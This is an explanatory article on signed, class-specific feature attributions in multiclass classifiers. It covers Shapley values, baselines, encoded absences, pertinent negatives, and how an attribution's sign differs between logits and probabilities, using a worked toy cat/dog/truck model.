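# Signed, class-specific feature attributions in multiclass classifiers

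## Classifiers, class scores and signed attributions

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as an email to "spam" or "not spam", or a photograph to "cat", "dog" or "truck". A feature attribution explains one such output by giving each feature of the input (a word, a pixel, a blood test result) a number for its contribution. Class-specific attributions give each feature one signed number per class. A positive number means that the feature pushes the model's output toward the class, and a negative number means that it pushes the output away. The signs are easy to interpret with two classes, but with three or more, the same feature of the same input can count for a class under one reasonable definition and against it under another.

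### Logits, softmax and log-odds

A typical classifier works in two steps. It first computes a raw score for each class, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

Exponentiating makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the terms add up to 1. A class's probability therefore depends on all the logits, not only its own.

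*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the simplest model of this kind, multinomial logistic regression. Each class has its own weight for every feature, and the logit of a class is the weighted sum of the feature values plus a constant called the intercept. For example, a toy model might classify photographs as cats, dogs or trucks using three features, each either present (1) or absent (0), and no intercepts.

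| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of sharp focus | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight of fur | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Weight of pointed ears | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Logit with all three present | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Probability with all three present | 0.727 | 0.268 | 0.005 |

With no features present, all three logits are 0, so each class has a probability of 1/3. With all three features present, the exponentials of the logits are about 148.4, 54.6 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 204.0, gives the probabilities in the last row.

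Log-odds are another way to express the same output. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds: zero at an even chance, positive above it and negative below. For a class among several, the one-versus-rest log-odds set its probability against the total for all the other classes, $\ln\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$. For "dog" in the example this comes to $\ln(0.268/0.732)$, or about −1.01. It is also possible to set one class against a single other class. The softmax denominator then cancels, and what remains is the difference between two logits:

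$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{cat}}}{p_{\text{dog}}} = z_{\text{cat}} - z_{\text{dog}} = 5 - 4 = 1$$

The word "logit" comes from the two-class case, where, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, the model's single score is the log-odds of one class. In a softmax over three classes, the differences between logits are log-odds, but an individual logit can't be interpreted this way.

### Dividing an output among the features

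An attribution explains one chosen output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes how this works for a neural network with several output neurons. The user picks a target neuron, usually the one for the correct class, and the method returns each input feature's contribution to that neuron. For images, the result is often a heatmap, with red for pixels that raise the target output and blue for pixels that lower it.

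The method also needs a baseline to compare the input with. This is a reference input, or an average over many inputs, that represents the absence of the features. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) suggests a black image for image networks. In the toy model, the natural baseline is the input with nothing present.

Write $f_c(x)$ for the chosen output of class $c$ on input $x$, $b$ for the baseline and $\phi_i^c$ for the attribution of feature $i$. The attribution is additive if the parts sum to the whole change:

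$$\sum_i \phi_i^c = f_c(x) - f_c(b)$$

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing explanation methods share one additive form, a constant plus one term per feature. They call an exact match between this sum and the model's output "local accuracy"; *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls the same requirement "completeness". Because the terms add up to the output, each attribution has the same unit as the output. An attribution of 2 to a logit means two points of that logit, and 0.2 to a probability means twenty percentage points.

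In the toy model, each feature adds its weight to the logit regardless of which other features are present, so its attribution is that weight. For "dog", the attributions sum to 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which is the full rise from the baseline logit of 0. Lundberg and Lee give the general formula for linear models with independent features, in which each attribution is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its mean.

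Gradient times input multiplies each feature's value by the rate at which the chosen output changes with that feature. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) credits the method to Shrikumar and colleagues. The method is a first-order approximation around a baseline of zero, so it returns the weights exactly for the toy model's logits, but for a curved output such as a probability, the attributions need not add up to the total.

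### Shapley values

Most outputs are not linear, so the effect of adding a feature depends on which other features are already present. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, illustrate this with the logical expression "1 OR 1". Hiding either value alone leaves the result at 1, so a method that removes one feature at a time would wrongly assign no importance to either value.

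Their remedy is the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for sharing out what a group of players earns together. The features are the players. For any set $S$ of features, let $v(S)$ be the chosen output when only the features in $S$ are known, minus the output when none are. A set $N$ of $n$ features can be put in $n!$ different orders. Write $B_r$ for the features that come before feature $i$ in order $r$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is then

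$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{r=1}^{n!} \bigl[v(B_r \text{ with } i) - v(B_r)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the change in the output when feature $i$ is added to those already present. The sum runs over every order in which the features could be added, so the Shapley value is the feature's average effect on the output.

In the "1 OR 1" case, a person who knows neither value assigns probability 3/4 to an output of 1. Learning either value makes the output certain, so the first value revealed adds 1/4 and the second adds nothing. Each value comes first in half of the orders, so each gets an attribution of 1/8, and the two attributions sum to the rise from 3/4 to 1.

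Four properties single out this rule, and no other rule has all four:

- Efficiency: the values sum to $v(N)$, which is additivity under its game-theoretic name.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every set of other features receive equal values.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the chosen output, whatever else is present, receives zero.
- Linearity: the values for a weighted sum of two outputs are the same weighted sum of the values for each.

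*Shapley in Context* (2026), which explains classifiers of financial text, computes attributions for each class's probability, then subtracts those for class $j$ from those for class $i$ to see what moves the prediction from $j$ to $i$. Because the attributions are linear, this gives the attributions for the difference between the two probabilities without running the model again.

Applying the rule exactly takes a lot of computation, because the number of feature sets doubles with every added feature. Štrumbelj and Kononenko reduce the computation by drawing random feature orders and reference inputs and averaging the resulting changes. They calculate that, in the worst case, about 65,000 draws per feature are enough to put 99% of the estimates within 0.01 of the true value, however many features there are. In their experiments, about a thousand draws already gave a fairly low error.

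### One set of numbers per class

Class-specific signs were part of this approach from early on. Štrumbelj and Kononenko choose a class label, usually the predicted one but possibly any other, and explain the classifier's output for that label. A positive contribution raises that output and a negative one lowers it. In one of their examples, a decision tree and a random forest (a collection of many trees) both classify an animal as a bird. The explanation for the tree uses only the animal's feathers, while the one for the forest divides the contribution among its two legs, lack of teeth, feathers and lack of hair. All of these features support "bird", and explaining the output for "fish" or "mammal" would require a separate set of contributions.

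Current software computes all the sets at once. Lundberg and Lee named their version of the method SHAP, for "SHapley Additive exPlanations", and a widely used software library has the same name. For a model with several outputs, the SHAP documentation describes an array whose three dimensions are samples, features and outputs. The additivity equation holds separately for each output, with a separate baseline value. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), the library returned a list of separate arrays until version 0.45.0, released in March 2024, which combined them into a single array.

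Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* that the Shapley properties require attributions to be computed separately for each class. Suppose a rule assigns each feature a vector of credits, one per output, and satisfies all four properties for vectors. Linearity lets one break the problem into pieces in which only one output changes, and within each piece the other three properties prevent features from receiving credit for any other output. The attribution for "dog" can therefore depend only on the model's "dog" output, and a method that mixes outputs must violate at least one of the four properties.

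The theorem applies only after someone has chosen the outputs. The three logits, the three probabilities and the three one-versus-rest log-odds each form a vector, and the Shapley properties apply equally well to all three vectors. *Shapley in Context* uses probabilities, whereas *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, uses the target class's logit and keeps that target fixed even when the classifier would assign the masked image to another class.

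### Why two classes are easy

The choice of which class's score to explain matters little when there are only two classes. A two-class model needs only one logit $z$, which the sigmoid function turns into the probability of the first class, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The second class has probability $1-\sigma(z) = \sigma(-z)$, so its log-odds are $-z$. By linearity, each feature's attribution for the second class's log-odds is the negative of its attribution for the first class's.

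Probabilities behave in the same way. The second class's probability is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the first's. The constant 1 does not change with any feature and so contributes nothing, which leaves

$$\phi_i(1-p) = -\phi_i(p)$$

Whatever favours one class counts against the other by exactly the same amount.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko open with a two-class example, a model that predicts whether a passenger survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. The model gives one adult woman in third class a 67% chance of survival, compared with 32% for passengers in general. Being female raises her predicted chance, while travelling in third class lowers it and being an adult lowers it slightly. They point out that they could have explained "survival = no" instead. That explanation has the same attributions with the signs flipped.

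The SHAP library handles this redundancy differently for different models. For two-class models built with XGBoost or LightGBM, which both combine many decision trees, it returns one array of log-odds attributions by default. For a two-class random forest from scikit-learn, it returns attributions for both probabilities, and the second set is the first with its signs reversed.

### What changes with a third class

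With more than two classes, evidence for one class is not always evidence against another. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a model that sorts reviews into positive, negative and neutral. One of its features is whether the text contains an exclamation mark, with example weights of 3.5 for positive, 3.1 for negative and −5.3 for neutral. An exclamation mark mainly counts against neutral, and it supports both positive and negative, so a single signed number could not represent its effect on all three classes.

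Class probabilities sum to 1, so a feature's attributions to all of them sum to zero. With two classes, one attribution therefore determines the other, but with three it determines only the sum of the other two. If a feature lowers the probability of "dog" by 0.2, the 0.2 may go to "cat", to "truck" or to both, or "cat" may gain 0.3 while "truck" loses 0.1. Attributions to logits do not have to sum to zero. In the toy model, those for fur are 2, 2 and −1, which sum to 3.

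With more than two classes, the attributions for one class no longer mirror those for another, which also makes them harder to plot. Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, discuss the waterfall plot, which stacks one signed bar per feature from the average prediction to the prediction at hand. It suits a two-class model, where each bar points toward one class or the other. With $k$ classes, each feature has a vector of $k$ numbers, which a single bar cannot show. Lin and Fukuyama instead draw a path through $k$-dimensional space, with one segment per feature, and project it onto two dimensions. Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, object that the usual practice of explaining each class separately ignores the fact that the probabilities belong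 to a single distribution.

The toy model has the same difficulty and is small enough to check by hand. Pointed ears have a weight of 1 for "dog" and 2 for "cat", so their attribution to the "dog" logit is +1 under both Shapley values and gradient times input. A photograph with sharp focus and fur but no pointed ears has logits of 3 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "truck", which gives "cat" and "dog" a probability of 0.488 each. Adding the ears lowers the probability of "dog" to 0.268 but raises its log-odds against "truck" from 3 to 4. Whether pointed ears count for or against "dog" therefore depends on which of these quantities one is explaining.

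## What it means for a feature to be present or absent

The sign of an attribution also depends on the baseline, because the baseline fixes what it means for a feature to be absent. The word "absent" covers three different situations:

- A feature has the value zero. A photograph without pointed ears gives the toy model a 0 for that feature, and the model uses this 0 as it would any other value.
- An explanation method hides a feature, whatever its value, and fills the gap with a reference value or an average over many values. Shapley values rely on this step because they compare outputs with and without each feature.
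- A picture lacks a concept that the model has learned to react to. A network may score "Irish setter" higher when a photograph contains no spaniel's snout, although no single input value records that the snout is missing.

A value of zero means the photograph shows no ears, whereas a hidden value leaves open whether it does. The two are equivalent only when the method uses zero as its reference value.

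### How the baseline sets the sign

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes three ways to compute an output when only some features are known. The single-reference version sets every hidden feature to one fixed value. The marginal version draws the hidden features from a reference population, regardless of the known ones, and averages the outputs. The conditional version averages only over cases that match the known features.

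For the toy model's logits, the single-reference and marginal versions both reduce to the formula for linear models: a feature's weight times the difference between its value and its reference value or population mean. The sign therefore depends on the weight and on whether the value lies above or below the baseline. The attributions for pointed ears come out as follows:

| Photograph | Baseline | Cat | Dog | Truck |
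|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without pointed ears | No features present | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Without pointed ears | Half of the images have pointed ears | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| With pointed ears | No features present | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| With pointed ears | Half of the images have pointed ears | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Under the all-absent baseline, a photograph without pointed ears matches the reference on that feature, so the feature's attribution is zero. Under the population baseline, the absence of pointed ears puts the "cat" logit one point below its average. Both attributions are correct, but they measure differences from different baselines. With a numerical feature, changing the baseline can also reverse the attribution's sign. If a longer body counts toward "dog", a length of 40 cm has a positive attribution for "dog" against a population mean of 30 cm and a negative one against a mean of 50 cm.

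The conditional version can give a positive or negative attribution to a feature that the model ignores. Suppose that half of the population has both fur and pointed ears and the other half has neither. The "truck" logit has a weight of −1 for fur and 0 for ears. For a photograph with both, the marginal version attributes −0.5 to fur and 0 to ears. In the conditional version, knowing either feature reveals the other, so the first feature added lowers the expected logit by 0.5 and the second doesn't change it. Averaged over both orders, each feature gets −0.25. The ears get a negative attribution because they indicate fur, although changing only the ears would not change the logit.

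A neutral reference is harder to find for images. Integrated Gradients, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages the gradient of the class output along a straight line from the baseline to the image, then multiplies each pixel's average by that pixel's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, this difference is zero for a black pixel, so the pixel always gets a score of zero. *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (Choi, Duplessis and Belongie, 2024) shows that Integrated Gradients with a black baseline overlooks dark parts of objects, such as the hull of a boat. Blurred baselines perform badly on blurred photographs, and noisy baselines give erratic scores to neighbouring pixels of the same object.

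Choi and colleagues instead build a separate baseline for each image. They alter the model slightly so that it does worse on that image, then search for a nearby image to which the original model responds as the altered model does to the real image. Confidence in the class should rise steadily along the path from this baseline to the image. For one network, ResNet-18, the rank correlation between position on the path and confidence was 0.97, compared with 0.69 for standard Integrated Gradients. This tests only the path, so a steady rise doesn't establish that the signs are right. The user still has to choose how far the baseline may lie from the image.

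The way an image is coded can also affect which features receive attribution. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes a class's score backward through a network and divides it among the inputs. If black pixels have the value 0, the black background of a handwritten digit gets no attribution. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) points out that rescaling the images to a mean of zero gives the background a non-zero value, so LRP can assign it a score. The explanation can then include places where a stroke is missing, even though the picture looks the same.

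### Encoded absences

A better baseline helps only if the missing item has an input of its own. The toy model has one for fur, but an image network has only pixels, and none of them stands for a missing snout. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, study how networks use such missing concepts. Let $C$ be 1 if a concept is present in an input $x$ and 0 if it is not, and let $f_j$ be the activation of neuron $j$, which may be an output neuron. The neuron encodes the absence of the concept, in the context of $x$, if

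$$f_j([x, C=1]) < f_j([x, C=0])$$

Adding the concept lowers the neuron's activation. A network can achieve this with a negative weight from another neuron that detects the concept, plus something else that activates the first neuron when the concept is missing.

By this definition, the toy model's "truck" logit encodes the absence of fur. A photograph of a truck contains no fur, so with a baseline in which all features are absent, fur gets zero attribution for "truck" even though it affects the logit. The same happens in image networks, because researchers usually compute the attribution for a class on images of that class, which seldom contain the concepts that count against it.

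Hesse and colleagues therefore compute attributions for the same class on images of other classes, which they call non-target attribution. In the toy model, this means explaining the "truck" logit for a photograph of a cat, where fur gets −1. They also search for the image patches that activate a neuron least.

One experiment used a small network trained to tell images with one green pixel from images without. All images also contained 8 to 12 pixels of other colours. For the "no green" output, Integrated Gradients on images of that class highlighted only the other coloured pixels. On images with a green pixel, it gave that pixel a negative attribution for the same output, in line with the learned weights. The "green" output also had negative attributions for the other coloured pixels, and the weights confirmed these too. Such pixels were equally common in both classes, so a real inhibitory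 effect can be useless for telling the classes apart.

Hesse and colleagues tested networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each channel (a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern), they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. In the VGG19 network, random patches lowered the mean activation from 2.98 to 2.68, while patches chosen for low activation lowered it to 0.94. The corresponding figures for ResNet-50 were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. The chosen patches lowered activation significantly more than random ones in all 512 channels of VGG19 and in 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50. These counts are less striking than they look, because the definition accepts any family of patterns as a concept and the patches were selected for low activation.

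The effect on predictions is more informative. For each correctly classified image, Hesse and colleagues picked the channel that mattered most and pasted the eight patches that activated it least near the image's border. This changed ResNet-50's prediction in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch showing another animal also adds evidence for that animal. When they prevented every neuron's activation from rising, the rates fell to 8.2% for the least activating patches and 3.5% for random ones. Inhibition alone therefore changes some predictions, but far fewer than 84%.

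A further experiment used photographs of skin lesions. Every benign training image contained a colourful patch and no malignant one did, so a network could learn the patch instead of the disease. A common remedy penalises the patch's attribution to the correct class. The extended version of this remedy also penalises the patch's attribution to "malignant" on benign images.

| Training | Accuracy without patches | Accuracy with patches on malignant images only |
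|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Penalty for the correct class | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Penalty for both classes | 0.81 | 0.59 |

A network trained on unbiased images also reached 0.81 without patches, and Hesse and colleagues conclude that their method removed the bias. The last column suggests that some bias remained, because their network recognised only 43% of the malignant images when these had patches, up from 17% with the simpler penalty. Hesse and colleagues also chose the strength of the penalty by its performance on unbiased data, which favours the results in the middle column.

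They warn that a negative non-target attribution does not by itself prove an encoded absence. Gradients are noisy, and the definition concerns what happens when a concept is added or removed, which an attribution does not test. Removing a snout from a photograph means painting something else in its place, and the replacement may have its own effect. They therefore also inserted the suspected concepts directly. Adding the patch to malignant images lowered the "malignant" output from −0.06 to −0.73, and the total negative attribution grew from about 927 to 1,469. Because the total was already about 927 without the patch, much of the negative attribution had some other source.

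### Pertinent negatives

An older approach looks for features that must stay absent for a classification to hold. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018) took the idea from medicine in *Explanations based on the Missing*. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever might have flu or pneumonia, and the lack of sputum and chills points to flu. Sputum and chills are "pertinent negatives" for flu, which means their absence is necessary for the diagnosis.

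For a classifier, the method searches for the smallest addition $\delta$ to the input $x$ that changes the predicted class $t$. Write $s_i$ for the score of class $i$. The search minimises the size of $\delta$ together with the term

$$\max\Bigl\{s_t(x+\delta) - \max_{i \neq t} s_i(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\Bigr\}$$

This term decreases until some other class scores higher than the original one by the margin $\kappa$. Another optional term keeps the altered input realistic. For a handwritten 3, the result can be a short horizontal line at the top, which would turn the digit into a 5.

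Dhurandhar and colleagues stress that a pertinent negative is different from a feature with a negative attribution. The absence of the line supports "3", while a feature with a negative attribution is usually in the image and counts against the class. The toy model illustrates the difference. A photograph with sharp focus and fur but no pointed ears has a logit of 3 for both "cat" and "dog". Suppose a tiny intercept breaks the tie in favour of "dog". Adding pointed ears would raise the "dog" logit from 3 to 4, but it would raise the "cat" logit more and change the prediction to "cat". Pointed ears are therefore a pertinent negative for "dog", even though their absence lowers the "dog" logit and has an attribution of −0.5 for "dog" under the population baseline.

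Dhurandhar and colleagues tested the method on a network that sorted a company's invoices into low, medium and high risk. Experts reviewed the explanations for 45 invoices and accepted 94.7% of the pertinent negatives. For one medium-risk invoice, the pertinent negative was the vendor's appearance on a list of forbidden parties, which would have made the invoice high risk. A different change could have made it low risk, but the search reports only the smallest change. The experts could judge whether an explanation was plausible, but their approval doesn't show that it describes the network correctly. This is less of a concern here because every reported addition did change the network's prediction.

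Pertinent negatives also need a baseline, because adding a feature requires a definition of its absence. In the digit images, a black pixel represents absence. For data in general, *Learning Global Transparent Models Consistent with Local Contrastive Explanations* (2020) describes choosing a "base value" for each feature, such as its median. Colour photographs are harder because their background can be any colour. *Leveraging Latent Features for Local Explanations* (2019) notes that if the background is brighter than the object, raising the object's pixel values toward those of the background would count as adding something, even though it would make the object disappear. Its proposed method adds named concepts instead.

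*Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative amounts to finding a counterfactual explanation, a small change to the input that changes the prediction. Unlike an attribution, a counterfactual explanation directly shows what a particular change would do.

### Attribution signs and the effect of removal

Many readers take a signed attribution to be a statement of this kind too. Choi and colleagues say explicitly that a negative value means removing the pixel raises the probability of the target class. The corresponding statement about logits is exactly true for the toy model with an all-absent baseline. Fur has an attribution of −1 for "truck", and removing it raises the "truck" logit by 1.

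With a population baseline, the reading already fails. Missing ears have an attribution of −1 for "cat", but there are no ears to remove. It can also fail under an all-absent baseline when features interact. Suppose a different model has learned that fur and pointed ears each count against "truck", but that the two together may be a dog leaning out of a truck's window. Its "truck" logit is

$$z_{\text{truck}} = -3\,\text{fur} - 3\,\text{ears} + 4\,\text{fur}\times\text{ears}$$

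The logit is 0 with neither fur nor ears, −3 with only one of them, and −2 with both. For a photograph with both, adding fur first changes the logit from 0 to −3, and adding it after the ears changes the logit from −3 to −2. Fur's Shapley value is the average of these changes, −3 and +1, which is −1. The ears get the same value by symmetry, so the attributions correctly sum to −2. But fur's attribution is negative even though removing fur from the photograph lowers the logit from −2 to −3.

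The calculation is correct. The Shapley value averages over all orders in which features can be added, including those in which fur is added to an otherwise empty picture, whereas removing a feature from the actual photograph corresponds only to the orders in which it comes last. The sizes of attributions can mislead for the same reason. *Shapley Sets* (2023) considers the function $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ at the point where all three features equal 1, with independent features of mean zero. Each feature gets an attribution of 1, although changing $x_2$ or $x_3$ has twice the effect of changing $x_1$.

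*Interpreting Undesirable Pixels for Image Classification on Black-Box Models* looks for the effect of removal directly, by searching for regions whose blurring raises a chosen class's score. In one photograph, blurring a man's moustache raised the score for "abaya", a garment worn by women. At first the search found different regions on each run. The paper suggests this happened because a class's score can rise either when its own logit rises or when the others fall. Steering the search toward one or the other made the results consistent. On 1,000 ImageNet images, blurring less than 4% of the pixels closed 45% to 49% of the gap between the top class's score and the maximum.

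### What attributions reveal about local behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that the problem in the "truck" example is general. Its theorems cover every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and every moderately rich class of models, a condition that neural networks easily meet. For such models, these methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves.

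An attribution that satisfies completeness doesn't determine how the output responds to a small change in the feature. Suppose two models each have a single feature, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. As the feature increases from 0 to 1, the first model's output rises steadily from 0 to 2, while the second's rises from 0 to 3 at the halfway point and then falls to 2. Completeness requires both attributions to be +2, the total change in output. But lowering the feature slightly from 1 reduces the first model's output and raises the second's.

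A rule can use the attribution to decide between two hypotheses, such as whether a small increase in the feature raises or lowers the output. Its score is the rate at which it correctly detects a rise plus the rate at which it correctly detects a fall. Random guessing scores 1, and no rule can guarantee a higher score across the whole class of models. This is a worst-case result, so some attributions for trained networks may still be informative.

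The theorems do not cover models known to be linear. In a linear model, dividing a feature's attribution by the feature's difference from the baseline gives the feature's weight, which determines the effect of any change to it. The theorems also do not cover features with only a few possible values, although the "truck" example shows that signs can be misleading there too.

Other knowledge about the model can also help. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it rules out some predictions on other inputs that the original prediction alone would have allowed. The paper proves that SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, because a deep enough tree can produce the same prediction and the same SHAP values while fitting almost any finite set of other predictions. SHAP values become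 informative once the depth has a known limit, because a tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ different outputs and so can't fit everything. However, an explanation can meet this standard by ruling out very little, and meeting it does not guarantee that any particular sign matches the effect of removing the feature.

The theorems also do not limit what someone can learn by rerunning the model on a changed input. In the "truck" example, one extra run without fur shows the drop from −2 to −3.

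## How the sign depends on the output being explained

Even with a fixed baseline, an attribution for a class can explain its logit, probability or log probability. With three or more classes, the sign can depend on this choice, because a feature can raise a class's logit while lowering its probability.

### When the logit rises and the probability falls

Write $w_{ki}$ for the weight of feature $i$ in the logit of class $k$ of a linear model. By the softmax formula, the logarithm of a class's probability is its logit minus a term that is the same for every class:

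$$\ln p_k = z_k - \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

As $x_i$ increases, the logit $z_k$ rises at the rate $w_{ki}$. The common term rises at the rate $\sum_j p_j w_{ji}$, which is the feature's mean weight over all classes, with each class counted in proportion to its current probability. The slope of $\ln p_k$ is the difference between these two rates. Multiplying by $p_k$ turns it into the slope of the probability itself:

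$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial x_i} = p_k\Bigl(w_{ki} - \sum_j p_j w_{ji}\Bigr)$$

Because $p_k$ is always positive, the bracket determines the sign. A small increase in the feature raises a class's probability only if the feature's weight for that class exceeds the probability-weighted mean. A positive weight is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary, since a class with a weight of −1 gains probability when the mean is −2.

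In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) derive the equivalent formula for neural networks, with the slopes of the logits replacing the weights. In *ECSEL*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) state the same rule for a classifier that learns a separate algebraic formula for each class.

In the toy model, pointed ears have weights of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "truck", so adding them always raises the "dog" logit by 1. The effect on the probability of "dog" depends on what else the photograph contains. The last row of the table below uses a fourth feature, wheels, which adds 4 to the "truck" logit and nothing to the others.

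| Already in the photograph | Mean weight of pointed ears | "Dog" before adding ears | "Dog" after adding ears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.333 | 0.245 |
| Sharp focus and fur | 1.46 | 0.488 | 0.268 |
| Wheels | 0.05 | 0.018 | 0.042 |

With sharp focus and fur, "cat" and "dog" share almost all of the probability equally, so the mean weight is close to halfway between their weights of 2 and 1. The weight for "dog" is below this mean, so ears move probability from "dog" to "cat". With wheels, "truck" has a probability of 0.965 and ears don't affect its logit, so the mean weight is close to zero. Ears then move probability from "truck" to both "cat" and "dog".

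The first row shows a limit of the formula. With nothing in the photograph, the mean weight equals the weight for "dog", so the slope is zero. Adding the ears still lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.333 to 0.245, because the slope describes only a very small change. As the value for ears increases from 0 to 1, "cat" gains probability and raises the mean weight above 1, which makes the slope for "dog" negative.

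Users of multinomial logit regression, another name for this linear model, have encountered the same reversal. In *Interpreting Multinomial Logit Coefficients*, Rodríguez fits the model to data on whether young men in 1987 were in school, at home or working. School is the reference outcome, so its coefficients are all set to zero. The indicator for Black men has a coefficient of 0.311 for working and 0.813 for being at home. Rodríguez says a common mistake is to conclude from the 0.311 that Black men were more likely to work. The coefficient means only that the ratio of their probability of working to their probability of being in school was 37% higher than for other men with the same education and experience.

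The average predicted probability of working is 0.728 with the indicator set to Black for everyone and 0.771 with it set to non-Black. The slope formula gives a fall because the coefficient for working, 0.311, is less than the mean coefficient, which is about 0.375 at the average probabilities for the non-Black setting. *Multinomial regression tables*, a guide to statistical software, also warns that a coefficient's sign need not match the direction of its effect on a probability.

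### Why probability attributions sum to zero

Because class probabilities always sum to 1, a feature's attributions to them sum to zero. For Shapley values, this follows from linearity and the dummy property:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \phi_i(p_k) = \phi_i\Bigl(\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\Bigr) = \phi_i(1) = 0$$

This holds for any baseline and any model that outputs class probabilities, linear or not. The slopes cancel in the same way, because deviations from a probability-weighted mean sum to zero when weighted by the same probabilities.

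The example is a photograph with sharp focus, fur and pointed ears, and the baseline has none of these features. Sharp focus does not affect the probabilities, so only the order of fur and ears matters. Adding the ears first changes the probabilities of "cat", "dog" and "truck" from 0.333 each to 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Adding them after the fur changes the probabilities from 0.488, 0.488 and 0.024 to 0.727, 0.268 and 0.005. The average change for each class is the Shapley value in the second row below. Each row for probabilities sums to zero, apart from rounding.

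| Attribution | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointed ears, to logits | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Pointed ears, to probabilities | 0.286 | −0.154 | −0.131 |
| Fur, to logits | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Fur, to probabilities | 0.108 | 0.089 | −0.197 |

Any feature with a positive attribution to one class's probability must have a negative attribution to at least one other class's probability. The ears have an attribution of −0.131 to the "truck" probability, although the "truck" logit does not depend on them. The attribution is negative because of how the ears affect the logits of the other two classes.

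Even with two classes, the size of a probability attribution also depends on the other features. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) shows that in a linear model, a feature's Shapley value for the probability, unlike its Shapley value for the log-odds, depends on the values of all the features and on how much they vary in the population.

### Weak positive contributors

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, call a feature like the pointed ears a "weak positive contributor" to "dog". Let $\xi_k$ be the feature's contribution to the logit of class $k$, meaning the logit with the feature minus the logit without it. The feature is a weak positive contributor to class $y$ if

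$$1 < e^{\xi_y} < \mathbb{E}_{k \neq y}\bigl[e^{\xi_k}\bigr]$$

The left inequality means that the feature raises the logit of class $y$. The right-hand side is an average over the rival classes, each weighted by its share of the rivals' total probability when the feature is absent. The right inequality means that the feature helps the rivals more, on this average, than it helps class $y$. Cai and colleagues prove that such a feature has a negative attribution to the probability of $y$, even though its attribution to the logit is positive.

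The proof uses the odds of class $y$, which are $e^{z_y}$ divided by the sum of $e^{z_k}$ over the other classes $k$. Adding the feature multiplies the numerator by $e^{\xi_y}$ and the denominator by the average on the right-hand side. If the denominator is multiplied by the larger factor, the odds fall, and so does the probability of class $y$.

In the photograph with sharp focus and fur, "cat" has about 95% of the rivals' combined probability before the ears are added, and "truck" has about 5%. Adding the ears multiplies the "dog" exponential by $e^1 \approx 2.72$ and the rivals' total by $0.953 \times e^2 + 0.047 \times e^0 \approx 7.09$. The odds of "dog" therefore fall from 0.953 to 0.365, and its probability falls from 0.488 to 0.268. If the photograph has only wheels, adding the ears multiplies the rivals' total by only 1.11, so the odds of "dog" more than double.

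Unlike the slope formula, this condition is exact for the whole step from absent to present. But it covers only one such step, because Cai and colleagues treat the attribution as the effect of removing the feature from the complete input. A feature that meets the condition can therefore still have a positive Shapley value. They also assume that a perfect "absent" state exists.

The theorem is relevant to heatmaps that give negative scores to parts of the object the classifier has recognised. Cai and colleagues point out that such a score can be correct if the part supports other classes more strongly, even though it looks like an error.

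### Negative scores in retraining tests

Negative scores of this kind can also distort ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a common test of attribution methods proposed by Hooker and colleagues. The test removes the highest-scored features from every image, retrains the model on the altered images and measures the loss of accuracy, which should be large if the method found the important features. Retraining lets the model adapt to the altered images, so their unusual appearance does not account for the loss. Hooker and colleagues found that many popular methods did no better than random scores.

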